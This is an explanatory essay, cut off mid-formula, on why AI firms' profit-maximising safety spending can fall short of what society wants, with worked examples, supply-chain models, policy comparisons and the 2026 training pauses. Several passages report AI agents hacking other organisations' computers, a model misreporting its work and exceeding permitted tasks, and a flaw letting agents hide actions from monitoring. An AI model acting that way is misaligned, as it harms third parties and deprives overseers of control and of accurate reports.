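# Aligning AI firms' profit incentives with a socially desirable level of safety

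## Why the most profitable level of safety can differ from the level society wants

Firms that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make them less dangerous by testing them, guarding them against theft and misuse, training them to refuse harmful requests, or delaying their release until engineers understand them better. These measures cost money, and a firm that wants the highest profit will spend only what it expects to recover through fewer lawsuits and fines or through customers who stay. Much of the harm from an accident may fall on people who neither own the firm nor buy from it, and the firm has no financial reason to take that harm into account. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

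The problem is much older than AI. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, analysed it for drivers, dog owners and blasting companies, and most economic writing on AI safety uses the same framework. *Safety effort* is what a firm spends, in money, staff, computing power or delay, to make harm from its AI systems less likely or less severe. The *private level* is the safety effort that maximises the firm's profit. The *target level* is the safety effort that society wants, which can also be stated as a *remaining risk*, the probability of a serious accident after that effort. A firm's *exposure* is the part of the harm from an accident that it bears itself, through damages, fines and lost business. *External harm* is the part that falls on others and that the firm does not pay for. The *safety gap* is the target level minus the private level.

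In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, assume that AI firms care only about profit. They call this an abstraction and do not find it plausible, but they use it as a kind of worst case because a firm's other motives will rarely push against safety. They also warn that treating firms as purely profit-seeking can be self-fulfilling.

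### A worked example

In Shavell's simplest example, an accident would do 100 units of harm, and the injurer can take no care, moderate care or high care. The probability of an accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm (probability times harm) gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. High care would prevent more accidents, but the extra 3 units of spending reduces expected harm by only 2. An injurer who owes nothing for accidents chooses no care, because care would only add to its costs.

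The AI example has the same structure but uses a smooth curve instead of three options. Its numbers are invented round figures that keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any real firm.

A firm is about to release an AI system. If it spends s million dollars on safety, the probability of a serious accident is

p(s) = 0.10·e^(−s/20)

If the firm spends nothing on safety, the probability of an accident is 10%, and every additional $14 million or so halves it. An accident does $10 billion of harm, of which the firm bears $1 billion and others bear $9 billion. The firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 10% chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million.

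Now take any party that would bear H million dollars of harm. It wants the smallest possible sum of spending and expected loss:

s + 0.10·e^(−s/20)·H

One more million dollars of safety effort costs a million dollars. That is the marginal cost, and it never changes. The marginal benefit is the expected loss that the extra million removes, and it shrinks as spending rises, because each million cuts a risk that earlier millions have already cut. Differentiating the second term gives a marginal benefit of (H/200)·e^(−s/20). Spending more pays as long as this figure is above 1, so the party stops where

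(H/200)·e^(−s/20) = 1

Solving for s gives the spending:

s = 20·ln(H/200)

Putting that back into p(s) gives the remaining risk, 0.10 × 200/H, or 20/H. (If H is below 200, the party spends nothing, since even the first million would save it less than a million.)

For the firm, H is 1,000, so it spends 20·ln(5), about $32 million, on safety and leaves a risk of 2%. For society as a whole, H is 10,000, which calls for spending 20·ln(50), about $78 million, and would cut the risk to 0.2%. The safety gap, the difference in spending, is about $46 million.

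| Safety effort ($ million) | Accident probability | Firm's cost: effort plus its own expected loss ($ million) | Total expected social cost: effort plus all expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 32.2 (private level) | 2% | 52.2 | 232.2 |
| 50 | 0.82% | 58.2 | 132.1 |
| 78.2 (target level) | 0.2% | 80.2 | 98.2 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 100.7 | 106.7 |

At the point where the firm stops, spending another $1 million on safety would save the firm about $1 million and society as a whole about $10 million. Raising spending to the target would leave the firm $28 million worse off in expectation and everyone else $162 million better off. The last row shows that a firm can also spend too much, because each extra $1 million beyond $78 million prevents less than $1 million of harm.

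Some of these results, such as a party with less to lose stopping its safety spending earlier, would hold for almost any curve on which risk falls with spending at a slowing rate. The size of the spending gap depends more on the curve. With the exponential curve, the gap is $20 million times the natural logarithm of total harm divided by exposure, so a firm that bore half the harm would underspend by only $14 million. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a power law instead, on the grounds that errors in machine learning tend to fall that way as training data grows. Under a plain power law in which doubling the effort halves the risk, a party with ten times as much to lose spends about 3.2 times as much and leaves about a third as much risk, compared with a tenth as much under the exponential curve.

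Tsoy's cost formula is identical to the one in the Gordon–Loeb model of 2002, from the economics of computer security. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates that model's well-known result that, for the two families of curves Gordon and Loeb considered, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the loss expected with no extra spending. Both parties in the AI example stay below this limit. The firm spends 32% of its $100 million expected loss, and society would spend about 8% of its $1 billion, so even a party that bears all the harm will accept some of it.

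### Where the gap comes from

The example simply assumes that the firm bears a tenth of the harm. Several mechanisms can cause such a shortfall, and they affect different parts of the calculation.

The plainest reason the most profitable level of safety can differ from the level society wants is that a product can harm people who did not buy it. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use before trial to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If its predictions are biased, the defendants suffer, not the buyer. They also mention future people, who cannot sue or switch to another firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. It gives sexual images made without the subject's consent as an example of harm that is not reflected in a product's development cost.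 Courts can make firms bear some of the cost of such harms. But according to an essay in Noema, developers in the US are generally liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions and the plaintiffs can prove that those precautions would have helped. Damages can also exceed what a firm is able to pay, and the legal site Lawfare points out that victims absorb the shortfall.

An AI system that could kill everyone could also kill the developer's owners and staff, so the developer would bear some of the harm from the worst accidents. A founder who took this danger seriously might well want more safety than would maximise shareholders' returns. But the developer counts its own loss, while society counts everyone's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that suffers from its product's side effects exactly as any household does.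 The developer still releases the product whenever the price of a licence exceeds its own share of the damage, although society would have to subtract the same damage once for every household in the country.

Customers, unlike strangers, can refuse to buy an unsafe product. Shavell gives the example of a water heater that bursts and floods the buyer's house. If buyers know which heaters burst, they pay less for those, so the maker has a reason to build better ones even where no court would hold it liable. This incentive depends on what buyers know. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot check, and add that neural networks are notoriously hard to explain, even for specialists. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that works poorly if the first failure is a catastrophe. They also cannot easily inspect how the firm works. *Catastrophic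 Liability* (2025) describes the safety practices and testing procedures of frontier developers, the firms with the most capable systems, as often highly opaque.

Suppose half of the firm's $1 billion exposure (H in the example) is business it would lose after an accident. If customers never learn whose system was at fault, the firm keeps that business and H falls to $500 million. The firm then cuts its safety effort from $32 million to $18 million, and the remaining risk doubles to 4%. Some of the extra harm falls on the firm's own customers, who would have paid for a safer product if they could have recognised one.

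A firm may also limit its spending on safety because its rivals can copy what it learns. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a method for catching dangerous behaviour would cost $30 million to develop and would save each of five firms $10 million. Together they would save $50 million, but no firm would spend $30 million on its own to save $10 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research is close to a public good and that firms are likely to do too little exploratory work on it. Such research has up-front costs and is mostly intangible, and economists find that intangible assets spread to other firms more readily than most. The paper infers this from general findings about research and does not measure it for AI safety. The argument applies better to a new training technique, which can spread to every competitor, than to guards on a firm's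 own servers, which protect only that firm.

Tsoy finds a related problem within the supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. Each business can make the model safer for its own use, while the provider can make it safer for all of them. The provider bears no direct cost from accidents in the basic version of the model, and earns from its safety work only what it can bargain for in access fees. Because it does not collect the whole gain, it may invest too little. The competing businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a business that lowers its own accident costs takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The analysis includes only costs that the businesses themselves bear, such as damaged reputations and penalties, so the provider may underinvest even when harm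 to outsiders is ignored. Tsoy considers lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes.

Low spending on safety research does not establish that the most profitable level of safety differs from the level society wants, though people sometimes cite it as direct evidence. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) estimated that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment research (roughly, work on keeping powerful AI systems under human control), about 0.3% of the venture capital that went to AI start-ups in 2024. Fox calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and meant it as a generous upper bound. Even if it is right, whether there is a gap depends on how much harm the next million dollars would prevent, which a comparison with venture capital does not measure.

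Finally, the firm and the public may disagree about the risk itself. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI causing an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. The survey did not compare firms with the public, but it suggests that informed people can disagree widely. Askell and colleagues think firms could be overconfident, since even the people who build neural networks find it hard to predict how they will fail.

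Disagreement about p(s) matters even if the firm pays for all the harm. Suppose the firm would bear the full $10 billion but believes the danger is a fifth of what the public believes, so it puts the probability of harm with no safety effort at 2% and the public puts it at 10%. The firm then spends $46 million, which leaves a risk that the public would estimate at 1%, five times the target. If the same firm has its original exposure of $1 billion, the two shortfalls compound and it spends nothing. But the firm could be right about the danger, in which case the target would be $46 million and a public that insisted on $78 million would be wasting the difference. Disagreement can therefore lead the public to demand too much safety spending, whereas the other causes, by construction, always make the firm spend too little.

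Competition for first place can widen the gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for returns, disregard for a danger that all competitors share, and the contest for the prize itself.

### Benefits the firm does not capture

In the example, making the firm pay for all the harm raises its exposure from $1 billion to $10 billion and moves safety effort to exactly the target. But firms also fail to capture all the benefits of their products, which complicates this remedy. A user who would have paid $100 a month for a $20 subscription gets $80 of value that the seller doesn't receive.

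The example has two more invented figures. The release would earn the firm $90 million before the costs of safety effort and accidents, and users would gain $50 million beyond what they pay. The total benefit to everyone, before those costs, is therefore $140 million.

With an exposure of $1 billion, the firm's best total cost is $52 million, so it releases the system and expects to make $38 million. Society loses because the release has an expected cost of $232 million and a benefit of only $140 million. If the firm is instead charged for the full $10 billion, its best total cost rises to $98 million. That is more than the $90 million it would earn, so it does not release the system. The full charge prevents the harmful release, but it also prevents a release with $78 million of safety effort that would have been worth $42 million to society.

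If the firm could collect the whole $140 million, it would release the system under the full charge and spend the right amount on safety. Guerreiro and colleagues in effect assume this by modeling the developer as a monopolist that charges each household everything the product is worth to that household. This keeps their model simple, but it also means the model cannot represent a useful product failing because it earns too little revenue.

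Uncaptured benefits do not always cause this problem, as Shavell's treatment of competitive firms shows. In his example, each unit of a product costs 10 to make, plus 2 for care, and causes 3 in expected accident losses. A firm that is liable for those losses sells at 15. Of five possible customers, who value the product at 40, 20, 17, 13 and 11, the first three buy. The customer who values it at 40 keeps a benefit of 25, but liability deters no one who values the product at more than its full cost. This works because the costs are incurred separately for each unit and the price covers them. A firm that develops an AI system pays a large part of its costs, including the cost of safety work, before the first sale. If it cannot charge more to the customers who value the system most, it may never recover those upfront costs.

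So the case against charging for all the harm is strongest for products with high fixed costs and large benefits the firm isn't paid for. That case supports addressing the missing revenue or reducing the charge. It does not support the private level of safety effort, which in the example leaves society $92 million worse off than if the firm had released nothing.

### How much to spend, and whether to release

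The $90 million firm decides how much safety effort to put into the system and whether to release it at all. Writers on AI safety often treat these as one decision, partly because both can involve delay. Three months of extra testing count as safety effort if they lead to repairs. Whether to release the system afterward is a separate decision, and a policy can get one right and the other wrong.

Shavell draws the same distinction between the level of care and the level of activity, such as how carefully someone drives and how many miles. In the earlier example, moderate care costs 3 and leaves expected harm of 10 each time. Suppose that doing the activity once, twice or three times gives the injurer total benefits of 40, 60 or 69. The third time adds 9 in benefit but 13 in total cost (3 for care and 10 in expected harm), so it is better for society if the injurer stops at two. But if injurers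 are liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, this one bears only the 3 for care, so it takes the right amount of care each time but does the activity once too often. For an AI firm, the activity might be the number of customers it serves, or the number of sensitive settings in which it lets the system run. A firm could meet every reasonable testing standard and still deploy a system in settings where the remaining risk outweighs the benefit.

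In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer first chooses how far to go beyond existing technology, and the uncertainty about harm grows with that distance. It can then try the system on a small group of users before deciding on a general release. Even an unregulated developer benefits from a trial, because bad results let it drop a product it would have regretted releasing. But in deciding whether to release, the developer compares the price of a licence with only its own share of the damage. A trial can therefore reveal enough harm that society would want the product withdrawn, even though the developer would still profit from selling it.

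## What makes a profit-seeking AI firm spend on safety

The firm in the previous section bears a tenth of the harm from an accident and still spends $32 million to prevent one. In practice, a firm's exposure comes from several commercial motives, which encourage different kinds of safety work.

The most direct incentive is the customer's own potential loss. A company that lets an AI agent read its files and send its payments can lose money whenever the agent exceeds its instructions. It will pay more for an agent that stays within them, and a cautious buyer such as a bank may refuse any other kind. Reputation also gives companies a reason to pay for safety when a model could harm their own customers. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a language model for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation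 suffers, so it is willing to pay for a safer model or train one itself.

The need to attract staff can motivate a firm to spend on safety as much as the need to attract customers. In *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham guesses that fewer than 100 people have the skills to lead research towards superintelligence, and that many of them won't simply join whichever firm pays most. If such people avoid reckless employers, safety spending serves partly to recruit them, and even a firm that cares only about profit would do it. The guess comes from an informal blog post. Researchers who badly want to be first would also push the firm to put less effort into safety.

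Investors also have reasons both for and against spending on safety. A lawsuit or a stolen model lowers the value of their shares, but so does a late product. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, its filing devoted about 94 pages to risks. One of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), was that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which must balance their owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Nottingham calls them "at most mission-constrained profit-maximizers". A reader replied that firms that need so much capital on a continuing basis have every reason to keep investors happy.

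Finally, a firm may spend on safety because an accident could lead to a new law, which can cost the firm far more than the damages it owes the victims. Here too the firm counts only its own share of that cost, since the law would also burden its rivals.

### One provider and many downstream firms

Tsoy's model, outlined in the previous section, includes some of these motives. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing downstream firms, which build products on it and bear the cost of accidents.

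The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each downstream firm then bargains one to one with the provider over its access fee. Next, each downstream firm decides how much of its own safety data to add. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce. Everyone foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one.

A downstream firm's cost per unit of output is

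a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of useful safety data behind the model as that firm uses it, a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for having little safety data, and β sets how quickly errors fall as data grows. Data that a downstream firm collects counts in full, because it fits the firm's own task. The provider's data fits less well, so Tsoy raises its quantity to a power between 0 and 1 before adding it to the total.

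Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 downstream firms and β is 1, so each firm's accident losses are $10 million divided by n. A data point costs a downstream firm $1,000 and the provider $100, but the provider's points count only as the square root of their number, so 2,500 of them count as 50. The provider charges a flat subscription fee for access, and it and the customer split the gains from their deal equally.

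A downstream firm adds data until the next point saves less than the $1,000 it costs. With these numbers, it stops at n = 100, regardless of who supplied the data. If the provider supplies the equivalent of 50 useful points, each firm adds 50, and if the provider supplies 80, each firm adds 20.

Collecting 2,500 data points costs the provider $250,000 and saves its customers $1 million that they would have spent collecting data themselves. The provider receives half of that saving in fees, so it comes out $250,000 ahead. Collecting 10,000 points would save the customers $2 million, but the provider's half would only cover its $1 million cost. So it stops at 2,500, although the provider and its customers together would gain most from 10,000. As a group, the customers would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has spent the money.

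In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't make any product less safe, because the downstream firms bring the total up to 100 anyway. Tsoy proves more generally that downstream firms reduce their own effort by one useful point for each one the provider adds, until they contribute none. The provider's choice therefore affects the number of accidents only if it supplies more than the total at which its customers would have stopped. This is more likely when it has more customers, since the same data serves them all. With 100 customers in the example, each with the same potential losses, the provider would supply 136 useful points and the downstream firms none.

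Downstream firms take sales from one another, so they may instead aim for too much safety. The excess depends on the number of competing firms, m, and on how alike their products are, γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. By Tsoy's formulas, a cut in unit cost is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the whole industry. For five firms with γ = 0.8, that is 3.7 times as much. If β is 1 and the firms do at least some of the safety work themselves, they will aim for 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise joint profit.

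The excess is much smaller on Tsoy's measure of market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from cheaper goods to the industry's profits. The same five firms overshoot that benchmark by only about 9%, and two competitors never overshoot it. Adding competitors also doesn't necessarily make products safer. With more competitors, each firm produces less and has less to save by preventing accidents, so the total safety that downstream firms aim for falls.

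### Rules, fines and subsidies in the same model

Tsoy also works out how the provider and the downstream firms would respond to regulation. These are the results with the 20 downstream firms above.

| Policy | Provider's data points (useful equivalent) | Useful points added by each downstream firm | Total useful points per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 (50) | 50 | 100 |
| Each product must reach 150 useful points | 2,500 (50) | 100 | 150 |
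| Provider must collect 10,000 points | 10,000 (100) | 0 | 100 |
| Fines double the losses from accidents | 2,500 (50) | 91 | 141 |
| Subsidy pays half of downstream firms' data costs | 625 (25) | 116 | 141 |
| Subsidy pays half of provider's data costs | 10,000 (100) | 0 | 100 |

A safety rule for downstream firms has no effect unless it requires more than they already do, so a minimum of 80 would change nothing. A stricter rule makes products safer and never reduces the provider's effort, whereas weak regulation could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer et al. But a stricter rule also cuts profits, and if it were severe enough, downstream firms would stop using the provider's AI model.

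An upstream audit that requires the provider to collect up to 10,000 points only shifts the work to where it costs less. This can raise profits and market welfare, but to reduce accidents, a regulator has to require more than 10,000 points, which may drive the provider out of the market.

Fines raise total safety and cost the government nothing, but they also reduce profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies need public money, and their effect depends on who receives them. While downstream firms do part of the safety work, paying part of their costs makes products safer, even though the provider does less because its data now saves its customers less money. Subsidizing the provider leaves safety at 100, but the industry gains $750,000 while the government spends $500,000. A tax on the participants could therefore recover the whole subsidy and still leave them better off. Tsoy suggests financing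 part of the subsidy this way.

In an appendix, Tsoy considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only shifts existing costs from the downstream firms to the provider, the provider passes them back through higher fees, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. Additional liability increases the amount of safety data if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly shrinks the business, and safety effort can shrink too.

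These results apply to everyday errors, not catastrophes. Tsoy assumes that the cost of such errors grows in proportion to use and falls smoothly as training data grows. The model also assumes that downstream firms are identical, that access to AI never lets one of them drive the others out, and that enforcement is perfect. In the main text, market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so a downstream firm that invests "too much" by that measure may still invest too little once that harm is included. A second appendix adds consumers' harm, which usually strengthens the case for safety data if training prevents most of the harm. If training prevents little of it, the best amount of safety data can fall, because safer models are cheaper to run and firms then use them more. The model is purely theoretical, and Tsoy does not estimate b or β for any real industry.

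### When outside money replaces the firm's own

If downstream firms top up safety work to a fixed total, a charity that pays for some of it may only save them money. A September 2026 argument addressed to AI safety funders applies this reasoning to the AI companies themselves. If a charity supplies safety work that a company would have bought anyway, the company buys that much less, and the risk doesn't change. In the running example, a gift of finished safety work worth $10 million would cut the firm's own spending from $32 million to $22 million and leave the remaining risk at 2%. Only a gift worth more than $32 million would lower the risk.

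The second part of the argument is that visible failures make companies, voters and governments more cautious, so safety work that prevents small failures also removes some of the pressure that would have led to more safety later. Such work could therefore have almost no long-run effect. On this view, donors should pay for things companies wouldn't buy, such as policy advocacy, ways of verifying treaties, or ambitious research with no early commercial use. The argument includes the caveats that some companies may care about more than profit, and that safety staff who worry about catastrophes may do better work than staff who chase good scores on visible tests.

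The first part holds when the donor pays for finished safety work, which a company can use in place of its own. Research that makes safety cheaper has a different effect. Suppose a charity funds a method that doubles the effect of each dollar the firm spends on safety. The firm in the running example then cuts its spending from $32 million to $23 million, but the remaining risk falls from 2% to 1%. The $9 million cut would look like displaced safety effort to someone who looked only at the budget. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, lowering the price downstream firms pay for safety data raises the total amount they use.

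The argument also requires that the company would have paid for the work itself. No single firm would pay for the $30 million method in the previous section, for example, so a charity that funds it doesn't replace any company's spending. The same is true of any method that rivals can easily copy, even if it isn't especially ambitious.

The events of 2026 cast doubt on a further premise, that companies know their risks well enough to adjust their spending to them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that by Anthropic's own account its earliest incident occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A company cannot adjust its safety budget to a problem it has not noticed, so until it notices, outside work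 that reduces the problem does not displace the company's own safety spending.

The same delay weakens the second part. Public pressure depends on whether someone detects and discloses an incident, so outside work on detection would increase the pressure. Anyone who chooses not to prevent small incidents because of the reaction they might provoke accepts the harm those incidents cause, and is betting that governments will respond well and that the first serious failure will be survivable.

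Both parts of the argument describe effects that probably exist. But the argument includes no estimate of how much company spending falls for each outside dollar, and the advice to donors would be very different if it fell by 90 cents rather than 10.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses give some evidence about what leads a firm to spend more on safety.

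*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and shifted resources towards safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had earlier said that it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company also reassigned about 150 engineers.

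OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a further incident, and resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its permitted tasks, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

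On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company had put off the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

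Profit can explain much of this. Paying customers would notice the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, since a business can't rely on an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misdescribes its work. OpenAI also still had new products after shelving the model. It had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said that more would come soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

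Better security also protects the firm's own property, so a developer has enough reason to guard its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) even if it ignores harm to others. Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft of its intellectual property and model weights. The public benefits too, because a thief could use stolen weights to hurt people.

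The pauses after the summer's incidents are also what one would expect from a profit-maximising firm that had just learned its systems were more dangerous than it thought. Suppose the firm in the running example doubles its estimate of the risk. It raises its safety effort from $32 million to $46 million, which brings the remaining risk back to 2%. But the target level also rises by $14 million, from $78 million to $92 million, so the safety gap does not change. A firm can therefore make a real and sudden increase in safety effort without getting any closer to the level society wants.

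Amodei's six-week delay is harder to explain by profit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from his essay in which he calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading US firms are rarely more than a few months apart. In its own filing, Anthropic treats such delays as a threat to its revenue. But a company that markets itself as careful can earn something back by making a visible sacrifice, and Amodei used the same essay to ask for laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors as well.

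Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, but the rise can't show that they valued the delay, because the essay contained much else and a newly listed share can jump for unrelated reasons. Investors may also have known about the delay already. Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its filing before trading began, though it remains unclear whether this is the one Amodei announced.

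A delay in one training run also doesn't mean that a company has slowed down overall. Weeks before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. What Anthropic does in January should be more informative. If a rival has released a better model by then and Anthropic's safety work is unfinished, extending the delay would cost Anthropic more and be harder to explain by profit alone.

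### What the firms spend

Measurements of the share of staff, money and computing power that firms devote to safety would be better evidence than announcements. The figures that came with the pauses are the firms' own and describe changes rather than shares. Calculating a share from Anthropic's 150 engineers would require knowing how many engineers it has in total. It would also help to know what the 150 did before and how long they will stay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which is even less specific. OpenAI pledged more investment in safeguards and alignment. Fox's worldwide estimate in the previous section is rough and covers only alignment research.

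Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety spending. Guarding model weights improves safety but also protects the firm's property, and training an agent to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A firm could therefore report a large safety budget that consists mostly of work it would have done for its customers anyway. Delaying a release may be the most expensive safety measure, but its cost is lost revenue, which doesn't appear in a budget.

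Outsiders could measure some of this if firms gave them access. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's pace on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. The same access would let it count people and computing power, and would let outsiders check whether the spending works. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

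## Deriving the target from costs and benefits

To judge whether AI firms spend enough on safety, we need a target level as well as a full account of their spending. Economists usually derive the target by cost-benefit analysis. They express everyone's gains and losses in money and choose the option with the largest surplus. For safety effort, that means spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This rule gives the $78 million target in the running example.

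That figure assumes an accident would do $10 billion of harm, which is an invented number. The table shows how the target changes if the harm is a tenth as large or ten times as large. The last column is the $140 million that the release is worth to the firm and its users, minus the total cost.

| Harm from an accident | Target safety effort ($ million) | Remaining risk | Effort plus remaining expected harm ($ million) | Net benefit of releasing ($ million) |
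|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 32 | 2% | 52 | 88 |
| $10 billion | 78 | 0.2% | 98 | 42 |
| $100 billion | 124 | 0.02% | 144 | −4 |

Each tenfold rise in harm adds only $46 million to the target, because on this curve spending that much more cuts the risk to a tenth. But if the harm reaches $100 billion, the release is no longer worthwhile even with the ideal amount of safety effort. If the firm's exposure stays at $1 billion, it still spends $32 million and releases the system, so the safety gap doubles to $92 million.

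### Putting a value on deaths

Governments include deaths in cost-benefit analyses by using the value of a statistical life. Economists infer this value from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their own risk of dying, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

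Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. At $14.2 million per death avoided, $10 billion of harm equals about 700 deaths and $100 billion equals about 7,000. A measure that cuts the chance of an accident killing 7,000 people from 0.3% to 0.2% saves seven lives in expectation, so it is worth spending up to $99 million on.

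Setting the figure involves ethical choices as well as measurement. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, then withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission's 2026 Federal Register notice cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had objected that the approach had no sound rationale.

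The value of a statistical life is also based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who pays $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk usually cannot pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. An analysis of a catastrophe that threatens everyone has to account for the fact that each remaining dollar matters more to people as they give up more money.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

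An AI that might kill everyone might also make everyone far richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that danger would be worth accepting. In the model, which appeared in a journal in 2024, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person by a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Another year is worthwhile as long as

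δ · v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, so society should start. With a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, so it shouldn't. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up".

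When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and the value of life rises slowly. With a 1% annual risk, society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

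If γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's units is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. People soon have more to lose than to gain, so society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years.

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a large risk of extinction. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, wellbeing would rise from 6 to 7, so in a world without other growth, people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to about 7% in Jones's calculation.

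Longer lives change the answer much more. If AI raised consumption growth to 10% and also halved the death rate, the acceptable one-time risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2. This is because extra years of life keep their value as people get richer, unlike extra consumption. The result depends heavily on medical progress that nobody can yet predict. The model also treats the danger as fixed, although society could spend money to reduce it or wait until the AI was safer.

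### How much a country should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

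The formula for the best share of income to spend, s, is

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

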